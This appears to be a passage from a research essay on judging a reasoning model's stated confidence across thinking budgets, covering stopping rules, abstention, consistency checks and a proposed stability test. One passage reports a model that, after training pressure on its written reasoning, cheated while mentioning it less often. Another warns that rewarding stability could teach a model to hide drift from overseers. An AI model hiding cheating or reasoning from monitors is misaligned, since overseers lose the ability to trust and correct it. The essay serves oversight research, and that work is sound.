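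Overseers have to fit the correction on similar tasks with the same reasoning budget, because the recalibration that Xi and colleagues fitted on trivia questions worked poorly on other datasets.

In a third case, the stated confidence doesn't depend on the reasoning, and would be 92% after another 10,000 tokens whatever the model wrote in them. Waiting for a new figure would then only waste time. The extra thinking might still be useful, for instance if it reveals that the script deletes a backup folder, but the overseer would have to read the chain of thought or ask for a new recommendation to benefit from it.

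### The value of further computation

The approval example is a simple case of Russell and Wefald's theory of when to stop thinking, developed in the early 1990s. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computation used. If no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) relates this to Howard's earlier theory of what information is worth to a decision-maker. Here, the information comes from thinking rather than from outside.

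For a single block of thinking, the formula is

value = E[value of the best choice after thinking] − value of the best choice now − cost

which in the example is 0.74 − 0.20 − cost. Thinking has no value in this formula unless it might change the decision. If the model's figure could only move from 92% to 91% or 93%, the overseer would approve in any case and the thinking would be wasted. For the same reason, the value is highest near the threshold. With the same two possible end points, 99% and 60%, thinking is worth 0.69 to an overseer who starts at 90% and only 0.15 to one who starts at 97%. It is worth 0.65 at 88%, where the overseer would otherwise reject the script. An overseer who asks for more thinking only before approving something would miss that gain.

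This calculation assumes that the overseer decides right after the next block of thinking. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes this as a "myopic" approximation, which researchers use because the exact value is generally intractable. The approximation can make the overseer stop a model too early. If the model spends its first 1,000 tokens listing what the script does, its stated confidence may hardly change and those tokens will look worthless, even though the next 9,000 might reveal a fault. It is therefore safer to estimate the value of a whole budget level than of the next paragraph.

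The probabilities 32/39 and 7/39 are harder to find, because a stated 92% doesn't show how much further thinking would change it. An overseer could estimate them from past cases in which the model stated about 92% at the small budget and then continued to a larger one. The overseer would also need to know the outcomes of those cases to check that the later figures were calibrated.

### Declining to answer at different budgets

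Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested how extra reasoning affects a model that may decline to answer. They gave the 30 AIME problems from 2024 to two open models with 32 billion parameters each, s1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. They used budget forcing to fix the length of the reasoning at between 500 and 8,000 tokens. An answer counted only if the model's confidence was above a threshold of 0, 50% or 95%. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's tokens, which can be unreliable after a long chain of reasoning, rather than asking the model to state a figure.

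A right answer scored 1 and an abstention 0. A wrong answer scored 0 in one version, −1 in another ("Jeopardy odds") and −20 in a third ("high-stakes odds"). If a wrong answer scores −L, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50% for Jeopardy odds and about 95% for high-stakes odds. The approval example's 90% falls between the two.

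When the models had to answer everything, accuracy rose with the budget. At the 95% threshold, they gave few answers on a small budget but were very accurate, and as the budget grew they gave more answers with lower accuracy. Jurayj and colleagues point out that this drop doesn't have to mean worse performance, because the model is answering more problems. They also found that R1's average confidence in its right answers rose with the budget, even as the number of right answers grew.

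In an invented example, a model answers 5 of 30 problems with a small thinking budget, all correctly, and 15 with a large one, 13 of them correctly. Whether the 8 additional correct answers justify the 2 mistakes depends on how much harm a mistake does.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Score, small budget | Score, large budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 9 | 5 | −5 |
| 20 | 5 | −27 |

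With the odds in the approval example, the overseer should prefer the small budget or raise the threshold. If the model's confidence were calibrated, on average at least 95% of the answers above a 95% threshold would be right, but only 87% are. Accuracy far enough below the threshold is a sign that confidence has risen too far and needs correcting.

At Jeopardy odds, a 95% confidence threshold greatly improved both models' scores compared with answering everything. The models improved at similar rates when they had to answer every problem, but R1 did much better than s1 at large compute budgets when both could abstain. The test had only thirty problems, and the scores don't account for how much computation the models used.

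### Stopping when the reasoning levels off

An overseer could end a chain once further thinking no longer seems to add anything, instead of choosing a budget in advance. In *Thought calibration* (2025), Wu, Zhou and colleagues built rules for doing this from linear probes on the activations of three reasoning models. One probe estimates whether the model would give the same answer if stopped now as it would at the full budget. Its training labels come from the model's own later answers, so it doesn't need an answer key. Another probe estimates whether the answer the model would give now is right. Wu and colleagues then used 450 separate questions to choose stopping thresholds that should keep the error rate below a chosen level.

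In one example, a model has to find the remainder when the 1,994th term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. It gets the right answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, and the probe gives a 72% probability that this will be the final answer. The probability falls to 48% as the model rechecks its work, then rises to 98.5% at step 41, when the model gets 63 again.

On 50 questions similar to the training questions, the rules removed up to 60% of the reasoning tokens with little effect on accuracy. On AIME, GPQA and MATH-500, they removed at most 20%. The probe for right answers was overconfident, which Wu and colleagues attribute to questions the model can't solve however long it reasons. The probe for lasting answers generally kept to the chosen error rates.

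Compared with a fixed cap, the rule for lasting answers was more likely to shorten long chains and chains on questions that the model failed even with its full budget. That is sensible, because more thinking would not have helped, but it means that reasoning can level off at a wrong answer as well as a right one. A levelled-off chain suggests that more thinking would help little, but the overseer still needs a calibrated confidence to decide whether to approve.

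*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) trains a model to end its reasoning once its answer would no longer change. To find the points where it could stop, they forced answers at up to 40 points in each finished chain and marked those after which the answer stayed the same. On MATH-500, the training cut Qwen3-4B's token use by 40% and lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 94.7%. On other test sets, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 3.8 percentage points on OlympiadBench to a loss of 3.7 on Minerva.

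Once a reasoning chain is finished, it is much easier to tell when the answer settled. In one example, the forced answer was 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106, and then returned to 107 for good at 1,573 tokens. Someone watching live could not have been sure which 107 was final.

*VERS* (2026), which introduces a method of steering a model's reasoning, tests how much more thinking helps after an answer seems to have settled. On 387 questions, the model's answer settled after a median of about 540 tokens. When the model continued normally, it used another 2,388 tokens and reached 53.2% accuracy. Returning the settled answer instead lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, but ending the reasoning there and letting the model write out an answer lowered it by only 3.9. Most of the 13.7-point difference therefore came from writing the answer properly rather than from more thinking. The remaining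 3.9 points (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3) would still be worth 0.39 per question to an overseer who had to accept every answer at the approval example's odds.

### The case for testing stability

To correct a model's stated confidence, overseers need to know whether its claims were true, and they may not. A proof may be too long for them to check, a plan may be beyond their expertise, or a forecast may take decades to resolve. They can still test whether the confidence is stable by asking the model for the probability of the same claim at several reasoning budgets and comparing the answers.

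Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, argue for tests of this general kind. They find questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related in that way. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, even though nobody yet knows which.

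They applied this to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), assuming best play by both sides, so the score should barely change after Leela plays its recommended move. They measured how often the score changed across 400,000 positions, varying how many nodes (possible continuations) Leela searched.

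| Nodes searched | Change above 0.05 | Change above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% |

More search made Leela more consistent, though slowly. An eightfold increase in search, from 400 nodes to 3,200, cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Even at 3,200 nodes, the score changed by more than 0.25 in about 120 positions, and finding these mistakes didn't require a player stronger than Leela.

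Random sampling can also miss rare failures. In a check that rotated or mirrored the board, a search designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did. So a stability test should probably include questions chosen because they are likely to change the model's stated confidence.

But stability under longer reasoning is a weaker test than these. Rotating a board without pawns can't change who is winning, so one large difference between Leela's evaluations of the two boards proves that it made a mistake. A language model whose confidence drops from 92% to 60% after more reasoning may have found the fault in the script. Only a predictable change in confidence over many fixed claims shows that something is wrong.

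### The case against making stability the goal

A model that states 92% for every claim at every budget is perfectly stable, just as a model that never updates gets a Martingale Score of zero. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports something close to this. Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to every answer, and recorded the second answer. One of the models, OLMo-2 7B, never changed its answer when it had to respond at once, but when it could write up to 1,024 tokens first, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

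The results for Qwen3-4B on general-knowledge questions show why less stability can be better.

| Limit on the reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

About 10% of all answers switched between right and wrong with the short limit, compared with about 24% with the long one. An overseer who judged replies only by stability would therefore prefer the short ones, even though the challenge improved accuracy only when the model had room to reason.

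Lee also altered Qwen3-4B's activations to try to make it stand by its answers. With the strongest version, the model went from abandoning 6.1% of right answers to abandoning none, but corrections of wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy stayed the same. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test, and Lee found signs that the tendencies to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones are easier to separate in longer replies. Still, training a model to be stable could also make it correct fewer of its mistakes without making it more accurate.

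Errors can also be stable. In the experiments by Iwase and colleagues, models often gave the same wrong answer again after rewriting the end of a chain. Brown and colleagues accept this and treat a consistently wrong answer as settled. This choice made little difference to their training data, where labels based on the right answers differed from theirs at only 689 of 40,000 points. But those were mathematics problems with known answers, and overseers can't check whether stable figures are usually right when nobody knows the answers.

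The last objection is that training may change the stated confidence without changing the reasoning. If a model is rewarded for stating similar confidence at 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, it could learn to reason more reliably, or to judge the question alone and ignore its reasoning. The second seems easier to learn. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a similar result from a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% rarer, while the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

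Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The number of question pairs with badly mismatched probabilities fell from 19 to 5 out of 175, but bad mismatches between different wordings of the same question rose from 13 to 18 out of 104. That rise is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the benefit spread. GPT-4 is an old model, and the study used prompting rather than training, so the result is only weak evidence about what training would do.

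Stability is more useful as a check on a model's stated confidence than as a goal. A large, predictable drift gives an overseer good reason to distrust either the early figures or the late ones, but a lack of drift is only weak evidence that the figures are sound. Rewarding stability would also make drift a less reliable warning, because the model would learn to avoid showing it.

### What a fuller test would report

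A better test would measure five things for the same model and the same set of claims. Researchers have tried something close to each, but mostly in separate experiments.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | Closest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in confidence in a fixed claim between budgets | Predictable drift | He and colleagues, using a judge |
| Spread between runs at one budget | Chance differences that look like effects of the budget | Hägele and colleagues; Liptay and colleagues |
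| Accuracy at each budget | Confidence that rises without reason, or stays flat when it should change | Mei and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Change in confidence after a planted error | A figure that doesn't depend on the reasoning | *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* |
| Change in confidence after a sound correction | Stubbornness | *DERELAB*, using new facts |

A model that always states 92% would do perfectly on the first two measurements and fail the last two. The last two each need a control, because a model that lowers its confidence after any objection would pass them. The researchers should compare a planted error with a harmless edit of the same length, and a sound correction with an equally confident but mistaken one. The model's stated confidence should fall much further after the planted error and the sound correction than after their controls.

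Most tests with planted errors measure only whether the model still gets the right answer. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's reasoning and compares accuracy with and without it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) does the same with a wrong first step on hard mathematics problems. The wrong step lowered the accuracy of every model tested except Qwen3-235B-A22B, the best one. Adding a question about confidence to either test would be simple.

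Models may recover more easily from planted errors than from their own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, researchers inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into chains of thought about school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, distilled versions of R1 gave the right final answer even though their written reasoning still ended at a wrong one. In one case the reasoning ended at $20, but the model gave the correct final answer of $18. The models rarely did this with their own mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter version reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its chains without planted errors, and gave the right answer in about one in nine of those.

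The comparison isn't quite fair, because models make their own mistakes on problems they find hard. But it suggests that a fuller test should plant errors from the model's own failed runs, along with the argument that led to them. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B nearly always recovered from wrong answers planted without an argument.

Sound corrections are the least tested part. Lee's challenge gives no reason, and the feedback in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. When told that they were wrong, the chemistry models in that experiment abandoned 22% to 32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. Lee gives a formula for the effect of a challenge on accuracy:

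change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge raises accuracy only if a is below c / (c + k), where a is the accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers it abandons. This threshold is about 16% to 21% for the chemistry models and 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies.

A sound correction would instead point to a real fault, such as the line of the script that deletes the backup folder. Nobody seems to have measured stated confidence before and after such a correction yet and compared the change with the effect of a false one.

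The whole test would be practical, at 7,000 runs. With 200 claims, three budgets and five runs per claim at each budget, the first three measurements would take 3,000 runs. The two kinds of edit and two kinds of correction would add 4,000 more at a single budget. The same runs would also show how often a stated confidence of about 92% at one budget changes to 99% or 60% at the next, which the overseer in the approval example needs to know.

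Only the accuracy measurement needs a full answer key. To plant an error or write a sound correction, a researcher has to know that one step is false, which is often easier than knowing whether the final answer is right. An overseer who can't check a model's answers could therefore still run most of the test on the claims that matter. They would have to measure accuracy at each budget on other questions with known answers, and assume it is similar on the claims they can't check.
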